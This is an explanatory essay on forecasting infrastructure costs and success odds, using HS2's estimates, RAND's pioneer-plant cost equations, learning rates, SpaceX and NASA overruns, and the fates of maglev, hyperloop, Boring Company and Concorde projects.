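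The arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose an honest base estimate would be 100, and planners cut it to 60 to make the project affordable. A 60% uplift for risk raises the budget to 96, which is still less than the honest estimate without any uplift. Applying the same uplift to the honest estimate would have given 160, and reaching that from 60 takes an uplift of 167%.

A low base estimate makes the method fail only when planners have lowered it more than was usual in the reference class. Planners lowered the estimates for many past projects too, so an uplift measured from those estimates already corrects for the usual amount. Suppose that honest estimates for the past projects would have been 100, that planners typically lowered them to 80, and that the projects finished at 128. Their recorded overrun is 60%. If a new project's honest estimate is also 100 and planners lower it to 80,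 a 60% uplift gives 128, which is right. If they lower it to 60, the uplift gives 96, and the project overruns its budget by a third.

Suppose HS2's remaining work cost 37% more than an honest estimate, which is the overrun the consultants allowed for at P75. To reach today's figures, that honest estimate would have had to be between £46 billion and £54 billion. The base estimate was £27 billion, so it would have been 40% to 50% too low even by the ordinary standards of past projects.

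There is evidence of squeezing on this scale in only parts of the project. The £4.9 billion of assumed savings belonged to the 2017 estimate, which HS2 Ltd had since replaced. For the 2020 estimate, Stewart reports that the baseline costs in the main construction contracts "were driven down to what was perceived to be affordable", with optimistic assumptions about productivity. So his own review supports much of Budzier's case. But HS2 Ltd attributes about a third of the growth, excluding inflation, to inefficient work after construction began. A low base does not explain that part, though the uplift should have covered the usual amount of inefficiency, since past projects had it too.

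Stewart and Budzier are therefore both partly right. The allowance was small for a railway, but the larger error was in the figure the department applied it to.

### What officials could have known in 2020

Some of the evidence against the £35 billion was available at the time. Three months before the business case, the National Audit Office reported that HS2 Ltd's previous estimate, from 2017, had risen by 49% in two and a half years, before main construction. Under Flyvbjerg's own rule, planners who estimate worse than their predecessors need a larger uplift, and the 49% rise was good evidence of worse estimating. The Department for Transport acknowledged the auditors' findings but argued that the new estimate was more reliable because contractors' prices now supported almost half of it. In the previous estimate, 97% of the costs had been HS2 Ltd's own figures.

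Comparing HS2's estimate with the cost per kilometre of other railways would have been falsely reassuring, because the estimate was high by that measure but still far too low for the railway's own design. Consultants found it towards the top of the range for similar British projects, and HS2 Ltd's own comparison put it at three to four times the cost of European lines. HS2 Ltd attributed all but 8% of the difference to features particular to the project.

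The people who produced the base estimate were also poorly placed to question it. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), known as the Lovegrove Review, examined how officials had overseen HS2 Ltd. Interviewees said the company's board had a "fortress mentality" and its members had become cheerleaders for high-speed rail. Civil servants and ministers relied on the same unwieldy reports as the board, so they usually could not see cost problems that the board had missed.

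Kahneman had said the method would work against deliberate understatement only with independent checking. On HS2, an independent firm supplied the uplift, but the estimate it was applied to came from HS2 Ltd, the company that wanted to build the railway. Officials and outside advisers reviewed that estimate, though they worked largely from HS2 Ltd's information.

The error was large enough to change the case for building the line. In 2020 the department expected Phase One on its own to return £1.20 of benefits for every £1 spent. It has since calculated that the figure would have been between 30p and 40p if it had known the current costs.

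## How new technology and repetition change the odds

The base rates for roads and railways come from projects that mostly used familiar technology. Unproven technology lowers the odds of success, and a forecaster can estimate the effect before construction starts. Building the same thing repeatedly can improve the odds, but does not always.

### A model of pioneer plants

The most detailed evidence comes from chemical engineering. In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy was planning for synthetic fuels and needed to know why early estimates for first-of-a-kind plants were so poor. It hired the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Too few synthetic fuel plants existed to study, so *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) used confidential records from 34 companies on 44 broadly similar chemical, oil and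 minerals plants in the United States and Canada. The companies chose the plants, but RAND told them not to pick one merely because its cost or output had missed expectations.

The researchers first removed the effects of strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted the plant to produce, then divided each estimate by the plant's final cost in constant dollars. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, and those made when engineering was complete averaged 93%. A plant whose estimate was 49% of its final cost overran that estimate by 104%. The outside events that companies usually blamed explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

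Their equation for the accuracy of an estimate is:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111D − kP

- **N** is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology nobody has yet used commercially.
- **I** is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development.
- **C** is the number of linked process steps.
- **D** is the percentage of three minor items, such as land, that the estimate includes. It is a rough sign of how detailed the estimate is.
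- **P** measures how poorly planners have defined the project, from 2 for a complete design on a well-studied site to 8 for no engineering and no site.
- **k** is 0.04011 if the process has reached large-scale demonstration or commercial use, and 0.06361 if it is still in research and development.

The equation accounts for 83% of the variation among 106 estimates for 40 plants, with a standard error of about eight percentage points.

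A second equation predicts output in the second six months after start-up, as a percentage of what the designers intended:

output = 85.77 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91 (if the plant processes solids)

S is the number of steps that are new to commercial use, and W is a rating, from 0 to 5, of trouble with waste handling. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and material flows that engineers could calculate from the records of earlier plants rather than theory. This equation accounts for 90% of the variation among 43 plants, 22 of which failed to reach 85% of their design capacity.

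The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than those steps' share of the cost did. Merrow and colleagues explain that the steps form a chain, so the failure of a cheap step can stop production as surely as the failure of an expensive one.

### The same plant with old and new technology

Suppose engineers estimate that a plant will cost $100 million. The plant has an impurity rating of 2 and six steps, its estimate includes one of the three minor items, and its definition score is 4. Its process has passed a large-scale demonstration. With no new technology, the equation gives 1.122 − 0.043 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.160, or about 0.89. If new technology makes up half the cost, the result is 0.15 lower.

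| Technology | Estimate as a share of final cost | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 89% | $113m | 13% |
| Half the cost in new technology | 74% | $135m | 35% |
| Half the cost in new technology, process still in research and development | 65% | $155m | 55% |

Poor definition can increase overruns nearly as much as new technology can. If the engineers had estimated the conventional plant much earlier, with a definition score of 7, its overrun would have been 30%. A plant with the same score, half its cost in new technology and a process still in research and development would have an overrun of 120%.

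New technology also lowers output. Suppose the plant processes liquids, has a waste rating of 2, and engineers know 70% of its flows from earlier plants. With no new steps, it should run at about 101% of design capacity. This falls to 72% if three of the six steps are new, and to 62% if the new steps also reduce the known flows to 40%. In the last case, the plant would cost 20% more than the conventional one and produce 39% less, so each tonne of annual output would need almost twice as much capital.

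The equations probably fit these plants better than they would fit new ones. The researchers chose from some 400 facts about each plant and tested the equations on the same plants they had used to build them. Several estimates often came from one plant, so the 106 estimates are not independent. Engineers rated the development problems after the plants had opened, when they already knew the results. Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects before relying on it.

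The model also excludes estimates that managers had sent back to be reduced. This removes one obvious form of strategic misrepresentation, so the model describes how estimators misjudge new technology. A promoter's estimate for a new kind of train may contain both misjudgment and misrepresentation.

### From chemical plants to transport

RAND's coefficients are unsuitable for estimating the cost of a railway, which has no process impurities or chemical waste streams. The general pattern is more likely to apply. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, an earlier RAND study (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), found that innovation, poor project definition and later changes contributed to estimating errors in every type of system it examined, including weapons, public works and energy plants.

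A forecaster can apply RAND's questions to a proposed transport system by listing its main parts, such as the vehicles, track, power supply and signalling, and marking those that have never been used at full size to carry paying passengers. The marked parts' share of the cost helps predict the likely overrun, and the number of them that could stop the whole service by failing helps predict whether it will run reliably.

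A technology that has run only on a short test track is still unproven at full scale. RAND counted technology as new until a company had used it commercially, even if a pilot plant had worked. It found no relationship between a company's pilot facilities and its later results, although gaps in the data weakened that finding. It recommended demonstrations with equipment the same size as the commercial plant's.

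The model does not cover two of the four questions about success. Every plant in the sample was finished, so the equations give no completion rate. They also predict how much a plant can produce, but not how much customers will buy.

### After the first unit

A second plant should do better because its steps are no longer new. In the example, output would rise from 62% to at least 91% of capacity once the three steps had been shown to work, and to 101% if engineers again knew 70% of the flows. Merrow and colleagues say this holds only if the second plant comes after the first has started running, and if its designers receive what the first team learned and don't add unnecessary "improvements" that bring new uncertainty.

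A smaller overrun does not by itself mean a lower cost. If engineers estimated the first plant at $100 million and it cost $135 million, they can estimate the second at $135 million and be right. RAND's data could not show whether building costs fall as companies build more plants.

Economists often describe such falls with a learning rate, L, the percentage by which unit cost drops each time the total number built doubles:

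cost after d doublings = first cost × (1 − L)^d

Over several decades, solar panel prices have fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, ten doublings, from one unit to 1,024, reduce the price to 11% of its starting level. Wind power has also become much cheaper, though less steadily, and partly because turbines have grown larger.

Nuclear power has often become more expensive with repetition. France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, and later ones cost more per unit of capacity than earlier ones, even after inflation, though researchers disagree about how much more. At solar's learning rate, the nearly six doublings from the first reactor to the 58th would have cut the cost by almost three-quarters. Costs rose far more steeply in the United States than in France, while South Korea, which repeatedly built similar designs, has reported falling costs.

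The American nuclear programme did not meet RAND's conditions. In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors much larger than any then running, so they could not learn from the first large ones in time. Designs differed from site to site, and regulators demanded changes during construction. A reactor builder may wait a decade to use what it has learned, while a solar factory can correct a fault in the next day's panels.

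### Building from small units

In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner recommend modularity, which means making a large thing from many copies of a small one, as with Lego. Workers improve with each copy, factories can do much of the work, and early units can earn money while others are still under construction.

In *How to Solve Big Problems*, Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022) make a similar case for platforms, their term for standard designs that a company repeats and gradually improves. A company that starts small can change course or give up before it has spent too much, but a company building a dam doesn't have that option, because a dam is useless until it is finished.

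The main limit of the advice is that some projects, like the dam, are useful only when complete. Small units can also cost more for the same output. Big reactors spread the cost of safety systems and staff over more electricity, and developers of small modular reactors give up some of that saving in the hope of learning faster. A plan to build six such reactors in Idaho ended in 2023, after the target price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

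People can also decide what counts as modular after seeing the result. Ansar and Flyvbjerg list Iridium, Motorola's $6 billion satellite phone network, among the big corporate bets they contrast with platforms, even though it consisted of 66 near-identical satellites from an assembly line. Modularity can make a system cheaper to build without creating demand for it. Iridium's satellites worked, but too few people bought the phones, and it went bankrupt in 1999.

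### Reusable rockets

Ansar and Flyvbjerg take their main evidence from SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002. Musk wanted to reuse rockets, but the precedent was discouraging. NASA's Space Shuttle was partly reusable, and the programme cost $221 billion in 2012 dollars for 135 flights, or about $1.6 billion per flight. Judging by Ansar and Flyvbjerg's comparisons, carrying a kilogram to orbit cost about 11 times as much on the Shuttle as on the disposable Saturn V of the 1960s.

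Other ventures had done worse. NASA cancelled the X-33, a prototype for a reusable successor to the Shuttle, in 2001. Among private launch companies, Beal Aerospace closed in 2000 and Rotary Rocket in 2001, and Kistler Aerospace filed for bankruptcy in 2003.

SpaceX nearly joined them. Its first three launches failed, and it reached orbit only on the fourth, in September 2008. (Ansar and Flyvbjerg date its first success to March 2006, but that launch was its first failure.) Competitors still doubted that reuse would pay. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, said that SpaceX seemed to be selling a dream. United Launch Alliance, its main American rival, calculated that boosters would have to fly about ten times on average before reuse saved money.

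SpaceX first landed an orbital booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. It launched 31 times in 2021 and more than 130 times in 2024, and some boosters have now flown over 30 times. The rival's calculation was reasonable for a company with few customers, but SpaceX created much of its own demand by launching thousands of satellites for Starlink, its internet service.

This success does not show that a sceptical forecast in 2002 was wrong. If one venture in ten succeeds, a forecaster who gives each a 10% chance is right about the group, even though the one success will be a surprise.

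### Comparing SpaceX with NASA

Ansar and Flyvbjerg collected 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 and 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. Only some had usable figures for overruns:

| Measure | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with cost data | 118 | 16 |
| Mean cost overrun | 90% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Missions over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Missions with schedule data | 122 | 15 |
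| Mean schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median schedule overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Missions late | 9 in 10 | All |

NASA's and SpaceX's cost overruns are not comparable. NASA's are measured from its own estimate when it decided to build, while SpaceX's are the difference between the price it bid for a contract and what the customer paid. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer's bill can hardly rise, whatever the company spends, so SpaceX's 1.1% overrun is weak evidence of how well it predicted its own costs.

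Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the problem probably favours SpaceX, but argue that it cannot explain so large a gap. They point out that SpaceX could not have charged a tenth of its real costs and stayed solvent. NASA also checked the cost of developing the Falcon 9 rocket and its smaller predecessor, about $390 million, and estimated that doing the work itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion. This is good evidence that SpaceX was cheaper, but not that it kept to its budgets, because a company could spend double its private estimate and still be far cheaper than NASA.

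The price gap is also partly exaggerated. The $1,400 per kilogram figure for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy matches a $90 million launch carrying the rocket's maximum load of 64 tonnes. But $90 million was the price with the boosters recovered, and recovering them reduces how much the rocket can carry. Musk put the price of a fully disposable launch at $150 million, or about $2,300 per kilogram, which is still far below the Shuttle's price.

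The missions also differed, since many of NASA's were new scientific spacecraft, such as the Mars Observer, while SpaceX mostly sold transport to orbit. Comparing only two organisations cannot establish which of their many differences mattered. Fixed prices alone do not explain SpaceX's success, since The Space Review notes that Boeing's Starliner capsule, which NASA also bought at a fixed price, has failed to match SpaceX's Dragon.

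Schedules offer a better comparison, though an imperfect one. Repetition made SpaceX faster, at about four years per project against NASA's seven, but SpaceX still overran its own schedules by a similar percentage to NASA. The difference in overruns was not statistically significant, though with 15 SpaceX missions, only a large difference would have been.

### Four kinds of novelty

Promoters and critics use "unprecedented" to mean at least four things. The technology may be new, or a known technology may be built at a new scale, in a new location or by a new organisation. RAND measured features close to each of these. In the table below, a correlation closer to −1 means the feature was more consistently associated with low estimates or poor output.

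| What is new | RAND's measure | Accuracy of estimates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Share of cost in unproven technology | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Technology | Number of new steps | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Place | First commercial use in the US or Canada | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| Organisation | Company's first use of the technology | −0.17 | −0.34 |
| Scale | Plant capacity | – | +0.09 |

New technology is the factor most strongly linked to both problems. But the measures overlap, because a process that nobody has used is also new to every company and country, so the figures for organisation and place include some of the effect of new technology. Plant capacity is a poor measure of whether a project's scale is new, since a large plant may be no larger than earlier ones.

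An inexperienced organisation can fail with technology that works elsewhere. France already made nuclear fuel from plutonium when the US Department of Energy set out to build a plant to do the same in South Carolina. The estimated cost rose from $4.8 billion to $17.2 billion and the completion date slipped by 32 years before the government scrapped the plant in 2018. Federal auditors named inexperience in project management as a key reason, according to Engineering News-Record's *Halted MOX Plant Prompts Project Management Scrutiny*.

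The best comparison depends on what is new about the project. If the place is new, as with Edinburgh's trams, a forecaster can use similar projects elsewhere. If the organisation is new, other builders' first projects are a better guide. A project larger than any before it is harder to forecast, because the past projects most like it in method are all smaller.

### A known tunnel at record length

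The Fehmarnbelt tunnel will carry a road and a railway under the Baltic Sea between Denmark and Germany. Engineers have built immersed tunnels for more than a century by casting hollow sections on land, floating them out and sinking them into a trench. At 18 km, the Fehmarnbelt tunnel is about three times as long as its longest predecessors. Engineering News-Record's *World's Longest Immersed Tunnel Passes Milestone, But Faces Delays* puts the tunnel's cost at $8 billion. The tunnel needs ten special sections and 79 standard ones, each of which is 217 metres long and weighs 73,500 tonnes.

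This project looked well suited to modular construction. The method was familiar, a factory could cast nearly identical sections, and the owner, the Danish state company Sund & Bælt, already ran the Great Belt crossing. The factory had cast 15 sections by early 2026, according to the trade magazine Tunnel, but crews had not yet sunk any of them.

Problems with the *IVY*, a specialised vessel for lowering tunnel sections, put Danish construction of the Fehmarnbelt Tunnel about two years behind schedule, according to Femern A/S's *The Fehmarnbelt Tunnel will open in two stages*. The vessel consists of two linked units with 23 km of steel cable for lowering sections to a depth of 40 metres (Transport Journal, 2026). It was only one part of the construction process, but every section depended on it. RAND's measure, the number of new steps, would have been a better warning than those steps' share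 of the cost.

Crews sank the first section in early May 2026. Amundsen (2026), in *Femern Bælt*, reports that they had placed four of the 89 by 20 November, or just under 900 metres. The original plan was to tow one out about every two weeks. The remaining 85 would take a little over three years at that pace, but more than eleven at the pace of the first six and a half months.

The slower figure is probably too pessimistic, because crews should improve with practice. But the next section is the first special one, which is shorter and wider than the standard ones and has a lower level for equipment. On 13 November divers found damage to its rubber seal. The owner calls the damage mainly superficial, but crews must repair it before they can continue. The tunnel will open to cars in 2032 at the earliest, three years later than planned, and only if the work speeds up a great deal.

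The railway has a separate problem that comes from the location, not the technology, so sinking the tunnel sections faster would not solve it. Germany's transport ministry said in July 2025 that the German line would not be ready in 2029, mainly because of slow permits. Germany now expects a connecting tunnel from the island of Fehmarn to the mainland to open "by 2035", according to Tageblatt's *Bund rechnet bis 2035 mit Fehmarnsundtunnel* (2026). Nielsen's *DSB forudsiger forsinkelse* (2026) reports that the Danish train operator DSB expects the rail link to be three years late.

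## What became of unconventional transport proposals

Records of overruns leave out abandoned projects, but for a new kind of transport the main uncertainty is often whether anyone will build it at all. The chance of success has two parts:

P(success) = P(finished) × P(meets its targets, given finished)

Suppose a city is considering a driverless tram of a type that nobody has opened before. If one such proposal in four ever carries passengers, and three in ten of those stay within their cost estimates, the same share as for British railways, the chance of success is 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5%. A forecaster who looked only at the overruns of finished projects would estimate 30%.

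Leaving out abandoned projects also makes the recorded overruns too small, because governments are more likely to give up on a project when its cost rises sharply. The ten invented tram lines overran by 32.5% on average. If the council had abandoned the worst one halfway, the record would show nine lines with an average overrun of 23%. In 2007 German officials expected a magnetic railway to Munich airport to cost €1.85 billion. By March 2008 the estimate had passed €3 billion and they cancelled the line, so the increase of more than 60% is missing from the record of finished projects.

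### Completion rates depend on where counting starts

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors between 1953 and 2008 and cancelled almost half of them. They cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 2007, largely because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast while construction costs and interest rates rose. Worldwide, builders have abandoned only about 12% of the reactors they started constructing. The two cancellation rates cover different countries, but much of the gap between them arises because the American rate includes many orders cancelled before construction began.

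| Projects | Counting starts at | Share finished |
|---|---|---|
| New light rail lines for England, planned in 2000 | Government plan | A handful of up to 25 by 2010 |
| American reactors, 1953–2008 | Order | About half |
| Reactors worldwide since 1951 | Start of construction | At most 88% |
| Privately financed infrastructure in developing countries since 1990 | Signed contract with finance in place | At most about 95% |

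The last two figures are upper limits because some of those projects are still under construction and could yet fail. The 95% figure comes from World Bank records, which also count contracts that governments or companies cancelled after opening. It does not apply to a proposal that has only a drawing and a press release, because most weak proposals drop out before anyone signs a contract.

None of these projects used a radically new kind of transport. No register of such proposals exists, so the evidence has to come from following individual cases.

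### Magnetic levitation

Maglev trains float above their track on magnetic fields. Germany opened a 31.5 km test track for its version, Transrapid, in the 1980s. In the 1990s the government planned a line from Hamburg to Berlin for about DM 9 billion, to open around 2005. It cancelled the line in 2000, when costs were rising and passenger forecasts had fallen. The Munich line was Germany's second attempt. In 2006 a train hit a maintenance vehicle on the test track, killing 23 people.

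Shanghai bought German maglev technology in 2001 and opened a 30 km airport line to regular passengers about three years later, at a cost of roughly 10 billion yuan. The trains still run. Officials planned to extend the line to Hangzhou, but residents protested. China built its national high-speed network with ordinary wheels and rails.

Central Japan Railway (JR Central) is building the Chuo Shinkansen to carry passengers from Tokyo to Nagoya in 40 minutes at 500 km/h. It first promised to open the line in 2027 at a cost of 5.52 trillion yen. The estimate was 7.04 trillion yen in 2021, and JR Central's *Notice Concerning Total Construction Costs for the Chuo Shinkansen Section* (2025) raised it to 11.0 trillion. This estimate for the Tokyo–Nagoya section alone exceeds the 9.03 trillion yen that JR Central's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) gives for the whole route to Osaka.

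The new estimate is 99% above the first, but it includes inflation. Higher prices account for 2.3 trillion yen of the latest increase, including a reserve of 1 trillion for future rises. Without that 2.3 trillion, the estimate is 58% above the original, close to the P80 for British railways. Brittle rock, soft ground and other construction difficulties added 1.2 trillion. Most of these problems are common in long tunnel projects. The novel technology explains at most about a tenth of the latest increase, because better specifications added 0.4 trillion and only part of that was for the magnetic track.

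The governor of Shizuoka, a prefecture on the route, opposed construction there from 2017, partly because tunnelling might reduce the flow of the Oi River. The resulting delay has little to do with levitation either. A successor allowed construction in July 2026 (Kyodo News, *Shizuoka gov. OKs start of construction for stalled maglev train project*, 2026). The company then promised a new schedule by the end of the year, but in November its president said it would miss that date too (Jiji Press, *JR Tokai to Delay Release of Maglev Line Opening Schedule*, 2026).

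Another Jiji report, *Nagoya Station for Maglev Line to Be Completed in 2033 or Later* (2026), cites an official who said the station would not delay the opening because the Shizuoka section will take longer. If so, the line will open at least about six years late. JR Central used 2035 in its financial calculations but said this was not a forecast.

### Small driverless vehicles

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers in several countries designed small automated cars that would run on their own tracks and take passengers straight to their stop. The American government paid for a demonstration system in Morgantown, West Virginia, to link the separate campuses of the state university. Early estimates put the cost at around $15 million, and officials wanted the system running before the presidential election of November 1972. They demonstrated it that autumn, but it didn't open to the public until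 1975, and the first phase cost more than $60 million. By 1979 the system had five stations, close to the original plan, and it still carries students.

Supporters expected other cities to copy it, but few did:

- **Rosemont, near Chicago.** The defence company Raytheon built a test track in the 1990s and hoped to sell the suburb a line. The plan collapsed when the estimate reached about $50 million a mile.
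- **Masdar City, Abu Dhabi.** Planners wanted pods to replace cars throughout a new city. They opened two passenger stations in 2010 and dropped the rest of the network.
- **Heathrow airport.** A 3.8 km line, costing about £30 million, opened between a car park and Terminal 5 in 2011. The airport considered a larger network but never built it.

### Trains in vacuum tubes

Elon Musk published a design in 2013 for the Hyperloop, in which pods would travel through a tube with most of the air pumped out. The paper estimated that the journey from Los Angeles to San Francisco would take 35 minutes and that the system would cost $6 billion, or $7.5 billion for a version that also carried cars, but it gave no opening date. A company called Hyperloop Transportation Technologies later tried to develop the idea.

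The paper's $20 ticket would repay only the construction cost, leaving no money for interest, electricity or staff. Carrying 7.4 million people a year each way for 20 years makes 296 million trips, and dividing the $6 billion construction cost by that number gives $20.27 per trip.

Musk's $6 billion estimate comes to about $17 million a mile over the 350 miles given in Tesla's copy of the paper. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 700mph hyperloop train to cost billions more than expected* describes leaked documents in which Hyperloop One, the best-funded company in the field, estimated $84 million to $121 million a mile for a route in the San Francisco Bay Area, five to seven times Musk's figure. Land there is expensive, but even the company's estimate for a route from Dubai to Abu Dhabi was $52 million a mile.

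Hyperloop One aimed to have lines in service by 2021. It raised more than $450 million, built a short test track near Las Vegas and, in 2020, carried the first passengers in a hyperloop pod, according to Reuters' *High-speed transportation firm Hyperloop One to shut down, says report* (2023). In 2022 it gave up on passengers to focus on cargo. It never won a contract to build a working line, and its last employees would leave at the end of 2023, McBride reported in *Once buzzy startup Hyperloop One to shutter* (2023).

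Other firms are still trying to develop hyperloops. The Dutch company Hardt delivered a 420-metre test track in the Netherlands. One company in its group went bankrupt in 2026, but investors then put in several million euros, according to IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026). Germany's research minister intends to provide €100 million for a hyperloop project there, and Eurailpress' *Airbus, Hochtief und andere gründen Mode5-Konsortium* reports that two large engineering companies have joined a consortium to commercialise the technology. That is more serious backing than hyperloop has had for some years, but the tests are still tiny. A pod travelling at 600 miles an hour would cover Hardt's whole track in under two seconds.

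### The Boring Company's tunnels

Musk also founded the Boring Company, which digs narrow tunnels for electric cars. Its early plans called for carrying passengers at up to 150 miles an hour. According to EBSCO, cars went 40 miles an hour at the first demonstration, held in 2018 in a test tunnel in Hawthorne, California.

The Boring Company's first public system opened at the Las Vegas Convention Center in June 2021. The company's *Accelerate Civilization With Subterranean Technology* gives a fixed price of about $47 million for three stations and 1.7 miles of tunnel, while ElonX's *The Boring Company Projects*, a list compiled by enthusiasts, gives $52.5 million for the whole project. Either price is cheap for a tunnel, but as with SpaceX's launches, a fixed price doesn't show what the company spent. The service was useful but differed from the early plans, with human drivers carrying passengers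 at up to 35 miles an hour.

Larger projects did less well:

- **Chicago to O'Hare airport.** Fortune (2018) described a 17-mile journey in 12 minutes. The company estimated the cost at about $1 billion. According to The Architect's Newspaper, a new mayor effectively ended the project in 2019.
- **Baltimore to Washington.** The company planned 35.3 miles of twin tunnel in 2017 but later stopped the federal review, as Fortune (2026) reports.
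- **Los Angeles to Dodger Stadium.** The 3.6-mile route was still waiting for environmental approval when the company removed it from its website, according to Planetizen (2021).

The Boring Company has still grown. *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Las Vegas system has carried more than four million passengers and that the county has approved a network of 123 stations. The Las Vegas system remains the company's only working one. As of late November 2026, a two-mile extension did not have permission to open (Focal News, *Boring Co.'s Vegas Loop Paradise Road Expansion Not Approved*, 2026). A tunnel in Nashville has been delayed from late 2026 to 2027 (Focal News, *Third Boring Machine Arrives at BNA*, 2026).

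Dubai expects to open four stations in 2028 for $153.8 million, according to The National (2026), and the United Arab Emirates has agreed to more than 150 km of additional tunnel. The Emirates also led the $3 billion investment, so it is not independent evidence of demand. In September 2026 Musk promised a trip from Austin to San Antonio in under 30 minutes. Begeek's *Hyperloop au Texas, la nouvelle promesse d'Elon Musk sent le déjà-vu* (2026) notes that the announcement was an AI-generated video with no timetable or technical details.

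### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde, a supersonic airliner, for £150 million to £170 million, with flights to begin around 1970. Development cost more than £1 billion in the money of the day, and passengers first flew in January 1976. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft. Concorde did what its engineers had promised, but nearly all of those airlines withdrew as fuel prices rose and governments restricted supersonic flight over land. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them, until 2003.

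### How far each proposal got

In the table below, "planned scale" means the size of the line or fleet that its promoters originally proposed, excluding later extensions.

| Proposal | Test track or prototype | Permission and finance | Public service | Planned scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg–Berlin maglev | Yes | No | No | No | Cancelled 2000 |
| Munich airport maglev | Yes | No | No | No | Cancelled 2008 |
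| Shanghai airport maglev | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running |
| Chuo maglev | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Not yet | Under construction |
| Morgantown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Running |
| Rosemont | Yes | No | No | No | Abandoned |
| Masdar City | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Opened 2010, then cut back |
| Heathrow pods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opened 2011 |
| Los Angeles–San Francisco Hyperloop | Yes | No | No | No | Never begun |
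| Hyperloop One | Yes | No | No | No | Closed 2023 |
| Chicago–O'Hare tunnel | Yes | No | No | No | Dropped 2019 |
| Baltimore–Washington tunnel | Yes | No | No | No | Paused |
| Las Vegas Convention Center tunnels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running |
| Concorde | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Retired 2003 |

All 14 proposals had a test track or prototype, so having one did not distinguish the successes from the failures. Seven secured permission and finance. Six of those have carried passengers, and the seventh is under construction. Only four reached roughly their planned scale, and the longest of them is Shanghai's 30 km line.

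Most failures in this list came before construction. But the list is hand-picked from proposals famous enough to have left a record, and a different selection could easily change the result. For example, adding the slower maglev lines that have opened near Nagoya, in Changsha and in Beijing would raise the share in public service from 6 of 14 (43%) to 9 of 17 (53%).

Counting every announcement makes the success rate look lower. By July 2022 ElonX had listed 23 Boring Company projects, from finished tunnels to ideas that Musk had only discussed with politicians. Two were open to the public, both in Las Vegas.

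| What counts as a Boring Company proposal | Open to the public by July 2022 |
|---|---|
| The three in the table above | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| All listed projects except those marked "potential" | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Every listed project | 2 of 23 (9%) |

If all 23 replace the three Boring Company rows in the main table, and the Los Angeles–San Francisco route counts only once, the overall share falls from 43% to 7 of 33, or 21%. Hyperloop One also chose ten winning routes in a worldwide competition in 2017 and built none. Counting each of those routes lowers the share to about one in six.

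Which of these percentages to use depends on how far the project has progressed. An investor who has just heard about a tunnel needs the rate for announcements, while a city with a signed contract needs the rate for contracts. The broadest count is also a little unfair to the company, because it includes some test tunnels that the company never meant to open to the public and some projects too recent to have opened by 2022.

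### The Channel Tunnel and the great canals

People who defend ambitious proposals often cite works that seemed impossible until they were built. One example is the Channel Tunnel, which took three attempts. The British government stopped the first, on which digging began in the early 1880s, because it feared an invasion. Britain withdrew from the second in 1975 to save money. The third succeeded, and the tunnel opened in 1994, about a year late. Construction costs overran by about 80% in real terms and financing costs by about 140%. The first shareholders lost most of their money, although the tunnel's owner now makes a profit.

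A sceptic in 1973 would have been right that the Channel tunnel then under way would fail, but a later attempt succeeded. Forecasters therefore need to say whether they are predicting the outcome of one attempt, which is usually all an investor cares about, or the eventual success of the idea.

The Suez Canal opened in 1869 after ten years' work instead of the planned six. It cost more than double the 200 million francs the company had raised to build it. Some writers put the cost at 20 times the estimate, but they are comparing it with the earliest guess. Traffic in the first years was far below forecast, and the shares slumped. The canal later became extremely profitable, and the British government shared in the profits, having bought Egypt's 44% stake in 1875 for about £4 million.

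After leading the Suez project, Ferdinand de Lesseps raised money for a canal through Panama. Many small French investors trusted him because of Suez. But Panama had mountains, heavy rain and deadly tropical diseases, and his company collapsed in 1889, after about 20,000 workers had died. The United States took over in 1904 and opened the canal ten years later. The canal cost 70% to 200% more than early American estimates, depending on the estimate, but slightly less than a budget that engineers drew up after several years of work. Far more people know of the completed canal than remember that the first company to try went bankrupt.

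### What people remember

De Lesseps's investors showed survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by its survivors. People who have heard of Suez and Panama may not know about the canal planned across Nicaragua. A Chinese businessman's company won the concession in 2013, estimated the canal's cost at up to $50 billion and held a groundbreaking ceremony in 2014. It dug almost nothing, and Nicaragua cancelled the concession in 2024.

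Sceptics of new transport tend to mention Hyperloop and Concorde and leave out the successes, because an unusual system that works soon stops seeming unusual. A railway that hangs from an overhead track has run in the German city of Wuppertal since 1901. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Medellín began using cable cars as public transport in 2004.

The size of the distortion depends on how much more often people remember one kind of outcome than the other:

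remembered odds = true odds × (share of successes remembered ÷ share of failures remembered)

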